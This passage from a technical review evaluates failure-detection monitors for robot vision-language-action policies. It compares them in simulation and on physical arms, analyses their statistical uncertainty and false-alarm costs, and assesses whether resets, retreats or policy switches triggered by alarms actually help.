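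The table compares results for π0-FAST in LIBERO-10 and on the Franka arm. The Franka figures are averages over five random choices of the three held-out tasks.

| Score | LIBERO, familiar tasks | LIBERO, new tasks | Franka, familiar tasks | Franka, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP probe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| LSTM probe | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Euclidean distance to nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
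| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| logpZO | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Random network distillation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| STAC, one sample | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

On familiar tasks, the MLP probe did almost as well on the physical robot as in simulation. On new tasks its score fell to 0.64, and no other method did better. The paper suggests that the physical tasks, which include closing a door, pressing a button and unfolding a cloth, are so diverse that their failures have little in common. A t-SNE plot of the activations from the physical robot is consistent with this, since it shows no separate failure zone like the one in LIBERO.

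On new hardware tasks, STAC's disagreement score was usually higher for successful rollouts than for failed ones. The difference in failures may also explain this result, since STAC was suited to detecting the flailing that π0-FAST showed in LIBERO.

Even the probe's 0.64 may not come entirely from detecting failure. The rollout continues after the robot succeeds, and in two example successes the MLP's running score stops rising once the task is complete. In a failed rollout, the score can keep growing until the time limit. A probe that detected only task completion would therefore rank failures above successes by the end, without giving any early warning of failure.

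Thresholds transferred poorly as well. With calibration on familiar tasks, the false-alarm rate on new hardware tasks was above its target.

### The same monitors in simulation and on hardware

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the same set of monitors in VLABench and on a Franka arm. The hardware test used 20 rollouts of each of six tasks. The researchers marked by hand when each failure began and counted every later moment of that rollout as a failure. The table gives AUROC computed over individual moments.

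| Monitor | Simulation | Stack blocks | Knife into bowl | Lift spoon | Move candy bag | Move coffee bag | Pour coffee beans | Mean of the six tasks | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MLP from *SAFE* | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| LSTM from *SAFE* | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
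| logpZO on activations | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Random network distillation | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| STAC | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Robometer, as released | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
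| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The averages printed in the paper don't equal the means of the six task values, and the paper doesn't explain why. The progress probe has the best printed average, but logpZO ranks first when the means are calculated from the task values. The text also describes the probe as best on the spoon task, while the table shows a better result for the fine-tuned Robometer.

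Seven of the nine monitors had lower mean scores on hardware than in simulation. The two probes from *SAFE* dropped the most, by 0.31 and 0.26. STAC was slightly below chance in both settings. The released version of Robometer scored about the same in both, perhaps because its training data already included many kinds of robot. The tasks, the version of π0.5 and the training data also differed between the two settings, so the physical robot may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

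On tasks held out from the monitor's training, the printed averages do match the values for individual tasks: 0.81 for the progress probe, 0.69 for logpZO and 0.60 for the MLP. This is the best evidence for the progress probe on hardware, but on the pouring task the probe strangely scored 0.26 when its training included that task and 0.84 when it didn't. Both figures come from the same 20 test rollouts, so an unlucky test sample can't explain the gap. The monitor's schedule might explain it, because leaving out some tasks can change the average demonstration length and therefore how fast the score rises over time.

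Elapsed time has a large effect on this measure, because every moment that counts as a failure comes after an onset. Suppose a successful and a failed rollout both last 100 steps, and the failure begins halfway through. A clock ranks the failed moments above all 50 earlier moments of the same rollout and, on average, above three quarters of the moments in the successful one. Its AUROC is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.75 + 50 \times 1}{150} = 0.83$$

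Bhardwaj and colleagues report no clock baseline, so it isn't clear that the progress probe did better than elapsed time alone would have. The logpZO result is harder to explain by elapsed time, because the logpZO score has no built-in time term.

Seligmann and colleagues also used the same monitors in both settings, and the results for one of them changed even more. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The hardware figures are means over the six tasks. The last row gives the policy's average failure rate, which is what random scoring would achieve.

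| Monitor | X-VLA, simulation | X-VLA, hardware | π0.5, simulation | π0.5, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, 32 samples | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of successive chunks | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| VLA-FAIL, both scores combined | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Random scoring | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

With X-VLA, STAC was nearly perfect in LIBERO-Plus but did worse than random scoring on five of the six physical-robot tasks. At its calibrated threshold, it caught none of the failures on those five. A developer who chose a monitor for X-VLA by its accuracy in the simulator would have chosen the one that did worst on the robot. With π0.5, STAC did much better on hardware than in simulation. The paper doesn't explain this reversal.

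The other monitors seem to have scored as well or better on hardware than in simulation, but the policies failed more often on hardware, which raises any monitor's score. With π0.5, the combined monitor's lead over random scoring fell from 0.55 in simulation to 0.34 on hardware.

Hardware results aren't always worse than simulated ones. The Foresight monitor from Zhang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.76–0.89 on three simulated benchmarks and 0.87–0.93 in three of its four hardware settings. Its use of earlier predictions was essential, since a version that scored each prediction separately had an AUROC of only 0.50–0.59 on hardware. The result with GR00T has a standard deviation of 0.10 across three data splits, so it is much less certain than the other two.

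### Calibrated thresholds on hardware

Seligmann and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of VLA-FAIL's two scores, using 20 successful rollouts per task. The false-alarm target is 5% for each score, so the combined target is 10%.

| Task | X-VLA, failures caught | X-VLA, false alarms | π0.5, failures caught | π0.5, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
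| Put red cubes in a drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Stack cups | 96% | 8% | | |
| Toy kitchen, several steps | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack two T-shaped objects | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Put a cup in a toy mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The paper reports identical results for X-VLA and π0.5 on the cup task. These results fit X-VLA's rollout counts but not π0.5's, so they probably belong to X-VLA, and the table in this report leaves the π0.5 cells for that task empty.

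Based on these results, the monitor is often useful, but its performance is hard to predict. With π0.5, it caught a third of the failures on one task and almost nine tenths on another. Seligmann and colleagues note that with only 20 calibration rollouts, a single unusual success can raise the threshold and make the monitor miss many failures. The paper does not explain the 33% false-alarm rate on the drawer task.

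Some of the 0% false-alarm rates are weak evidence because they come from very few rollouts. X-VLA succeeded in 22 of its 104 attempts at stacking the T-shaped objects. Calibration used 20 of those successes, which left two for testing. Neither raised a false alarm, but a 95% interval for the true rate extends from 0% to 84%.

In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues' probes for π0 caught essentially all failures but raised too many false alarms. On the Franka arm, the monitor's F1 at a 5% target was 0.15 with ordinary training and calibration and 0.24 with their contrast sets. Since the policy failed in about 58% of the test rollouts, these scores imply that the monitors caught only about 9% and 15% of the failures, respectively.

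For π0, the method's F1 was at most 0.67 at any target between 2% and 90%, while an alarm on every rollout would score 0.73. Constant alarms would be useless in practice, but a monitor that misses five out of six failures is only slightly more useful. The method worked better with π0-FAST, where its F1 of 0.64 at the 5% target implies that it caught about half of the failures.

Simulation may still help when physical rollouts are scarce. For π0, the main tests used 539 simulated training rollouts but only 76 physical ones. In another comparison, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe on LIBERO rollouts and calibrated it on the physical robot. Its average F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated only on physical rollouts. The gain is small and somewhat surprising, because separately trained versions of a policy can have different internal features.

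### Failures caused by changing the scene

To get enough failures, researchers often make the task harder. Seligmann and colleagues altered the scene in 456 of their 1,207 rollouts, for example by changing the colour of the blocks, adding objects or placing cups outside the usual area. The robot could still have completed every task, but the policies usually failed.

This method can make a monitor look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a robot makes 50 attempts in familiar scenes and fails 10 times, then makes 30 attempts in altered scenes and fails 27 times. A monitor that detects only whether the scene has been altered would catch 27 of the 37 failures (73%), missing all 10 in familiar scenes, and would flag 3 of the 43 successes (7%). Its balanced accuracy would be 83%, although it uses no information about how any attempt is going.

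Testing on a mix of familiar and altered scenes most directly favors the Mahalanobis distance, which is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The consistency score benefits less because it depends on the policy's actions. Separate results for familiar and altered scenes would show how much each score benefits.

*SAFE* and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't depend on altered scenes in this way, but both selected equal numbers of successes and failures for their tests. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 600 attempts to produce 30 failures. An even split compares monitors efficiently, but it doesn't show how rare failures might be in use.

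### What ten failures can show

The test by Bhardwaj and colleagues has ten failures per task. If a monitor catches eight of them, its estimated detection rate is 80%, but a much better or much worse monitor could easily have produced the same result. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for an observed detection rate of 80% in larger samples.

| Failures caught | 95% interval for the true share |
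|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
| 24 of 30 | 61–92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| 240 of 300 | 75–84% |

AUROC is just as uncertain. With ten failures and ten successes, an AUROC of 0.80 has a confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.0 under a standard approximation. Scoring hundreds of moments in each rollout doesn't solve this, because those moments are correlated. Most differences between monitors on a single hardware task are therefore too small to interpret.

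Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes even more data. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 successful rollouts without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 1% requires 299. The physical tests by Römer and colleagues (20 rollouts per task) and Ward and colleagues (16 recordings) were much smaller.

These calculations assume independent rollouts. Rollouts run on the same afternoon share the same camera position, lighting and gripper, so they can succeed or fail together. If $n$ rollouts are split evenly across days, with $m$ per day and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes within each day, they are equivalent to $n / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent rollouts. For example, 100 failures spread evenly over five days with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 34 independent failures.

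### Failure prevalence and the share of correct alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successes. In a balanced test, where half of all rollouts fail, about 94% of its alarms are correct. When failures are rare, most of its alarms are false because successes far outnumber failures.

| Share of rollouts that fail | Correct alarms per 10,000 rollouts | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Missed failures |
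|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% | 100 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |

AUROC, balanced accuracy and the false-alarm rate don't show this effect, because they don't depend on how common failures are. A paper can report the same good scores for a monitor whose alarms are correct 94% of the time and one whose alarms are correct 14% of the time.

In the published hardware results, a smaller share of alarms would also be correct if the policy failed less often. In the drawer test with X-VLA, 89% of VLA-FAIL's alarms were correct, but more than a third of the rollouts were failures. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 42% of alarms would be correct if the policy failed 5% of the time. Robometer caught 77% of failures and flagged 30% of successes on hardware, so about 12% of its alarms would be correct at that 5% failure rate.

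An operator's workload also depends on how fast the robot works. A robot that repeats a 30-second task continuously makes 120 attempts an hour. If 1% of them fail, the monitor in the table would raise about six false alarms and one correct alarm an hour.

If a policy fails in 1% of rollouts and a monitor catches 80% of those failures, the monitor needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be correct. Conformal calibration for that rate requires at least 123 successful rollouts, and the monitor would probably miss more failures at the stricter threshold. Monitors therefore have to become more accurate as policies fail less often, or a smaller share of their alarms will be correct.

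A monitor may still be acceptable when only a small share of its alarms are correct. Six false alarms an hour might be tolerable if each one only pauses the robot while a person glances at a camera image, but probably not if each one stops a production line.

### From the laboratory to robots in use

None of the five studies reports results from a robot doing its ordinary work in a home, warehouse or factory. The researchers chose the tasks, arranged the objects and recorded a limited set of attempts. The tests also don't measure how well a fixed threshold works over months of hardware wear, sensor drift and changes to the room.

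Robots may also fail in different ways in ordinary use than in laboratory tests. A robot that has performed the same task for weeks may fail mainly because of rare events, such as a damaged package or a person reaching into the workspace. A laboratory test with 30 failures per task would probably include few such events.

Records of interventions by remote operators could supply some of the missing data, but interventions don't always correspond to failures. A cautious operator may take over from a robot that would have recovered, and nobody can then observe how the attempt would have ended. Operators who supervise several robots may also miss failures. If operators see the monitor's alarms, their interventions no longer test it independently, because an alarm can prompt an intervention that is later counted as evidence that the alarm was correct.

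A convincing field study would fix the policy, monitor and thresholds in advance, then include every attempt over several months at several sites. The monitor would run live, but its alarms would be hidden from the operators so that they couldn't influence them. People who can't see the monitor's scores would judge the outcomes and mark when each failure began. The study would report attempts that an operator took over separately, since it's unknown whether the policy would have succeeded on its own.

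The study would also have to check rollouts without alarms. At a 1% failure rate, the monitor from the table above would raise 575 alarms in 10,000 rollouts, and the other 9,425 rollouts would contain 20 missed failures. A random check of 1,000 rollouts without alarms would find only about two of these failures, too few to estimate how many the monitor misses. It would be better to verify the outcome of every attempt, for example with a photograph of the final scene, and reserve the slower video review for failures and alarms.

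Even 10,000 rollouts would yield only about 100 failures, enough to measure a detection rate of 80% to within roughly eight percentage points. Correlated failures would widen that margin, so adding sites and days would help more than running one robot for longer on the same day. A baseline that uses only elapsed time, calibrated separately for each task, should run alongside the monitor.

The main results should be the share of alarms that are correct, the share of failures caught before they begin, and false alarms per hour of operation. Reporting these by site and by week would show whether the monitor gets worse as the hardware ages and whether one recalibration is enough to restore its performance.

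## Whether acting on an alarm helps

An alarm is useful only through the response it triggers. A person can stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. The robot can also back away and retry, or hand control to a stronger policy. If a cup has rolled under the table, a person can fetch it, but backing away won't help. If the alarm was false, backing away takes only a few seconds, but a reset ends an attempt that would have succeeded.

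### Replaying failures from saved states

*RESCUE* measures in simulation what different responses would have achieved. It runs a policy normally and saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. It then restores each saved state and continues from it several times, either letting the policy carry on or first running a fixed script. The script holds the arm still, releases any object the gripper may be holding and pulls the arm back before the policy resumes. This takes 20 or 30 steps, and both kinds of run must finish within the original limit of 220 steps.

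A little noise in the arm's movements makes the continuations differ. A state counts as recoverable if at least one available response has a 50% or greater chance of success. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so about 10 of 16 continuations have to succeed. The last recoverable state marks the recoverability horizon.

The study covers 1,562 rollouts, 262 of them failures, and 128,340 continuations. The policies are π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA. The table shows how many failures had at least one recoverable state. In the last two rows, the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions.

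| Policy and benchmark | Failures | Policy continues | Scripted retreat first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with more noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable state when both responses were available. The retreat also gave the monitor more time, moving the horizon later by a median of 40 steps among the 13 failures that were recoverable either way. With the weakened policy, however, the same scripted retreat made fewer failures recoverable. It uses up time and may drop an object that the robot was holding correctly.

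For 52 of the 66 failures, the policy had no good chance of success from any saved state if it continued, so an earlier alarm could have helped only if it triggered a different response. Where there was a horizon, a last point with a good chance of success, it came early, at a median of step 44 when the policy continued. Every monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures where the researchers could compare the two. However, with OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

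### The break-even false-alarm rate

Acting on even a timely alarm can do more harm than good. *RESCUE* uses ordinary logs to calculate this trade-off for stopping and resetting. It assigns a cost of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a successful rollout of median length. For OpenVLA-OFT, that rollout takes 97 steps, so each step costs $c = 0.1/97 \approx 0.00103$. Let $C$ be the average cost of completing a task without intervention, including resets and repeated attempts after failures.

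Without an alarm, a failed rollout runs until step $T_f$, and then someone resets the scene and the robot tries again. An alarm at step $t_d$ leads to the same reset and retry sooner, which saves $c(T_f - t_d)$. A false alarm at step $t_{fa}$ interrupts a rollout that would have succeeded at step $T_s$. It adds a reset and a new task attempt but saves the remaining steps, for a net addition of $1 + C - c(T_s - t_{fa})$.

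If a share $p$ of rollouts fail and the monitor catches a share $d$ of them, savings and costs balance at a false-alarm rate $f^*$ for which

$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d) = (1-p)\,f^*\,\big[1 + C - c(T_s - t_{fa})\big]$$

Solving for $f^*$ gives

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + C - c(T_s - t_{fa})}$$

The table gives the published inputs for the monitor that uses the time since the gripper last moved, with a threshold chosen to target 5% false alarms.

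| Input | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prevalence, $p$ | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures caught, $d$ | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average step of a correct alarm, $t_d$ | 133 | 129 |
| Step at which failures end, $T_f$ | 220 | 220 |
| Average step of a false alarm, $t_{fa}$ | 62 | 63 |
| Normal end of the interrupted successes, $T_s$ | 116 | 129 |
| Cost if nobody intervenes, $C$ | 0.297 | 0.255 |
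| Break-even false-alarm rate, $f^*$ | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a caught failure saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. A false alarm costs 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets, which cancels the savings from about 14 caught failures. There are 0.159 failures for every success, so

$$f^* = 0.159 \times \frac{0.879 \times 0.090}{1.241} \approx 1.0\%$$

In 10,000 rollouts, the monitor would catch about 1,206 failures, saving 108 resets' worth of time. It would also raise about 626 false alarms, losing 777 resets' worth. Overall, it would add 0.0835 resets' worth of time per completed task, a 28% increase over never intervening.

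A perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps, or 0.227 resets per failure. If each false alarm lost as much time as before, the detector would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 0.159 × 0.227 / 1.241 = 2.9%. The published range is 2.8–3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occur and which successes they interrupt. The limit is low because even perfect detection saves only the time the failed first attempt would have taken, and the robot still needs a reset and a second attempt.

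*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a similar limit for language-model agents. Even perfect failure prediction would raise their success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent mid-task also does harm.

### Monitors compared with never intervening

None of the monitors in *RESCUE* reliably beat never intervening on LIBERO-Plus, where both policies ran without added noise. Compared with never intervening, monitoring disagreement among π0.5's sampled actions added the fewest resets, 0.02 per completed task. A probe modelled on *SAFE*, whose false-alarm rate was far above its target, added the most, 0.50 per completed task.

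Choosing the threshold to minimise cost didn't help much. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the monitor raised no alarms on the test data at the chosen threshold. Responding to alarms with the scripted retreat instead of a reset reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no reliable saving.

In three of six tests with the weakened policy, acting on the *SAFE*-style probe's alarms led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a setting where 34% of rollouts failed. In a stricter comparison that treated variants of the same task as related, none of 15 combinations of monitor and test set showed a reliable reduction. The same monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on AUROC or timing, so a developer who relied on those measures would have deployed monitors that hadn't been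 shown to reliably reduce resets.

### When a failure causes damage

The result depends on weights that the researchers chose. They varied the weight on time, counting a median successful rollout as equivalent to between 0.05 and 0.5 resets, and the OpenVLA-OFT monitor in the worked example was not worth using anywhere in that range. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula shows a benefit from that monitor only when such a rollout counts as more than about 1.3 resets. This could be the case when a robot takes several minutes to assemble something and a person can reset the parts in one minute.

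The model also assumes that every retry has the policy's average chance of success. But if the policy can't handle a particular scene, retries there will usually fail too. Accounting for this would favour the monitor, because a difficult scene would produce several failed attempts that the monitor could cut short.

The most important omission is damage. The failures were all timeouts, and the model charges nothing for a broken glass or an injured person. Suppose a failure that nobody stops in time causes extra damage worth $D$ resets, and the alarm prevents it in a share $r$ of the failures the monitor catches. Each caught failure then saves an additional $rD$ on average. The cost of completing a task without intervention also rises by $pD/(1-p)$, since any attempt may cause damage. The break-even rate becomes

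$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,\big[c(T_f - t_d) + rD\big]}{1 + C + \frac{p}{1-p}D - c(T_s - t_{fa})}$$

The next table applies invented damage costs to the OpenVLA-OFT inputs. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%.

| Damage per failure, in resets | Break-even rate if every correct alarm prevents it | Break-even rate if one in four does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
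| 5 | 34.9% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 12.8% |

If every correct alarm came in time to prevent the damage, this monitor would be worth using once a failure did damage equivalent to 0.6 resets. If only one in four did, the threshold would be about 3.3 resets. The finding that monitoring isn't worthwhile therefore applies to harmless failures and shouldn't be extended to a robot that handles glass or works near people.

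However, a monitor whose alarms come too late isn't worth using, no matter how heavily damage is weighted. Every false alarm leads to another attempt, which may itself cause damage, so the monitor reduces total damage only if $dr > f$, where $f$ is its false-alarm rate. With the published figures, this means at least 8.2% of the correct alarms must prevent the damage. The average correct alarm came at step 133, and nobody knows how much damage would already have happened by then.

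### How late a repair can come

The time available also depends on how long the response takes to start. CheckVLA, the monitor by Liu and colleagues that compares predicted images with real ones, responds by having the same policy rewrite the rest of the current action chunk. The chunk has 50 actions, and the robot executes ten per second. A new query takes about 0.3 seconds, during which the robot executes three more actions from the old chunk.

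The deadline for a repair is the time after which none of the tested ways of rewriting the action chunk restores success. The researchers found it by disturbing simulated rollouts, for example by pushing an object, and trying several rewrites. An alarm counts as timely only if the new actions start before the deadline. The median margin among timely alarms was about 1.3 seconds.

The table shows how success in the disturbed rollouts depends on the delay between the alarm and the new actions.

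| Response | Success |
|---|---|
| New actions immediately | 55.8% |
| After 0.1 seconds | 53.2% |
| After 0.3 seconds | 47.6% |
| After 0.5 seconds | 42.0% |
| After 1 second | 31.4% |
| No early repair, wait for the next regular chunk | 34.0% |

Rewriting the chunk with a one-second delay did worse than ignoring the alarm until the next regular query. The monitor's detections are the same in every row, so the difference comes only from the speed of the response.

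Better detection would fix only some of the remaining failures. Annotators who reviewed 140 of them attributed 31% to missing or late alarms. In another 24%, the situation had become physically unrecoverable before the new actions could start, and in 14% the policy made an error that a correct alarm couldn't repair. Strong disturbances were easier to detect than light ones, but only 42% were recoverable, compared with 90% of light ones.

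Researchers can measure the deadline for an emergency stop on a physical robot. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) did this in *PREFAIL* with an arm that carries a box on a flat tray at maximum speed. They replayed a movement in which the box falls and applied the emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the box still fell, they tried an earlier stop next; otherwise, they tried a later one. Repeating this narrows the search to the last moment at which a stop keeps the box on the tray. The search assumes that stopping earlier is never worse. That is plausible for a sliding box, but a similar assumption did not hold for the scripted retreat in *RESCUE* in 8 of 20 closely examined failures.

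One monitor tracks how a box moves relative to a tray. In tests on 254 physical recordings, it had a precision of 94% and a recall of 98.5%. Alarms after the deadline counted as wrong. The monitor doesn't observe a learned policy, so these results are weak evidence about monitoring VLAs.

The robot slows down as the estimated risk rises. In one example, the box would have fallen after 0.86 seconds of a planned 1.2-second movement. With the monitor, the robot finished safely in 1.3 seconds, while moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. A false alarm delays the robot by only a fraction of a second, so false alarms can be much more frequent than with a monitor that triggers a reset.

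### Backing up and retrying

A robot can also retry without a person. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) uses a probe on the policy's activations to trigger a retreat. The controller reverses the arm's recent movement, including the gripper commands, and then lets the unchanged policy try again. The retreat can't put a displaced object back. The table shows success on LIBERO-10, with 2,500 rollouts per policy in each column. Both versions had twice the usual time limit, which included time spent retreating.

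| Policy | Without retreats | With retreats | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

These gains are the best evidence that acting on an alarm can help. A retreat only uses up time within the attempt, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily end a rollout that would have succeeded. The result for π0.5 is less certain than the other two because the gain fell from 1.6 to 0.7 percentage points on the random seeds that weren't used to choose the settings. The study didn't test retreats at random times for comparison, so it shows that the whole system helps but not how much the probe contributes.

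On the three shorter LIBERO suites, the change ranged from −0.4 to +5.1 percentage points. Landeg and Tambe explain the difference with a simple identity. If a response rescues a share $u$ of failures and spoils a share $h$ of successes, the success rate changes by

$$uF - hS$$

where $F$ and $S$ are the original shares of failures and successes. π0.5 succeeded 124 times as often as it failed on LIBERO-Object, so spoiling 1% of the successes there would outweigh rescuing every failure.

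In simulated rollouts without added disturbances, CheckVLA turned 21.6% of failures into successes and 2.7% of successes into failures, and the overall success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.9%. By the same calculation, if the 21.6% and 2.7% rates held for better policies, CheckVLA would lower the success rate of any policy that failed less than about 11% of the time.

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar response on a physical two-armed robot. Its monitor measures disagreement between successive plans. Before deployment, a vision-language model searches the demonstration videos for safe restart points, such as the moment just after a grasp. During a rollout, the system uses the policy's image features to track which of these points the robot passed most recently. After an alarm, it moves the arms back to that point, deletes the old plan and restarts the policy.

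The study ran each of six tasks 20 times under ordinary conditions, and again while a person disturbed the scene until part of the task failed. Each task had its own policy. The study replaced the monitor and the response one at a time to separate their effects.

| System | Success, ordinary conditions | Success, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Full system | 80.0% | 76.7% |
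| FAIL-Detect as the monitor, same safe points | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Same monitor, rewinding only until its alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Changing where the robot restarts removed nearly all of the benefit, while changing the monitor reduced it by 6 to 9 percentage points. Rewinding only until the alarm clears leaves the robot on the path that led to the failure. The disturbed test favours any form of recovery because every rollout needs to recover. The 13-point gain under ordinary conditions is more relevant to everyday use, but with 120 rollouts per system, its approximate 95% interval is 2 to 24 points. Returning the robot directly to the safe position also requires clear space between the two.

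RoboMonitor, the phase estimator by Ajith and colleagues, also triggered predefined recoveries on a physical robot that packed reels. It detected 15 of 18 failures, and 13 of the 15 recoveries succeeded. It had no false triggers in 40 trials, 35 of which ended in success. This approach suits narrow tasks with known failures, because engineers can prepare the right response in advance.

### Calling a stronger policy or a person

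Backing up doesn't help much if the policy then repeats the same mistake. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) instead switches from SmolVLA, with 450 million parameters, to a version of π0.5 with about 4 billion. A probe on the small policy's activations triggers the switch. Of 646 simulated rollouts that the small policy failed alone, the system rescued 10.1%. Switching at times chosen without the probe rescued 4.6%, and switching at random rescued 5.1%, with the large policy active for about as many steps.

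These controls are good evidence that the probe improves the timing of the switch, but they don't show that switching is a good arrangement. The large policy was active for 38% of the steps and rescued only a tenth of the failures, while in a pilot test it succeeded about 95% of the time when it ran from the start. Running the large policy throughout is therefore the better option when there is enough computing power.

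A person can handle failures that neither policy can, but needs time to notice the alarm and understand the scene. On a physical stove task, a monitor by Ahmed and colleagues caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator, who was already watching, stopped the robot. Someone supervising several robots might gain more time from an alarm, but could also need those two seconds to find the right screen.
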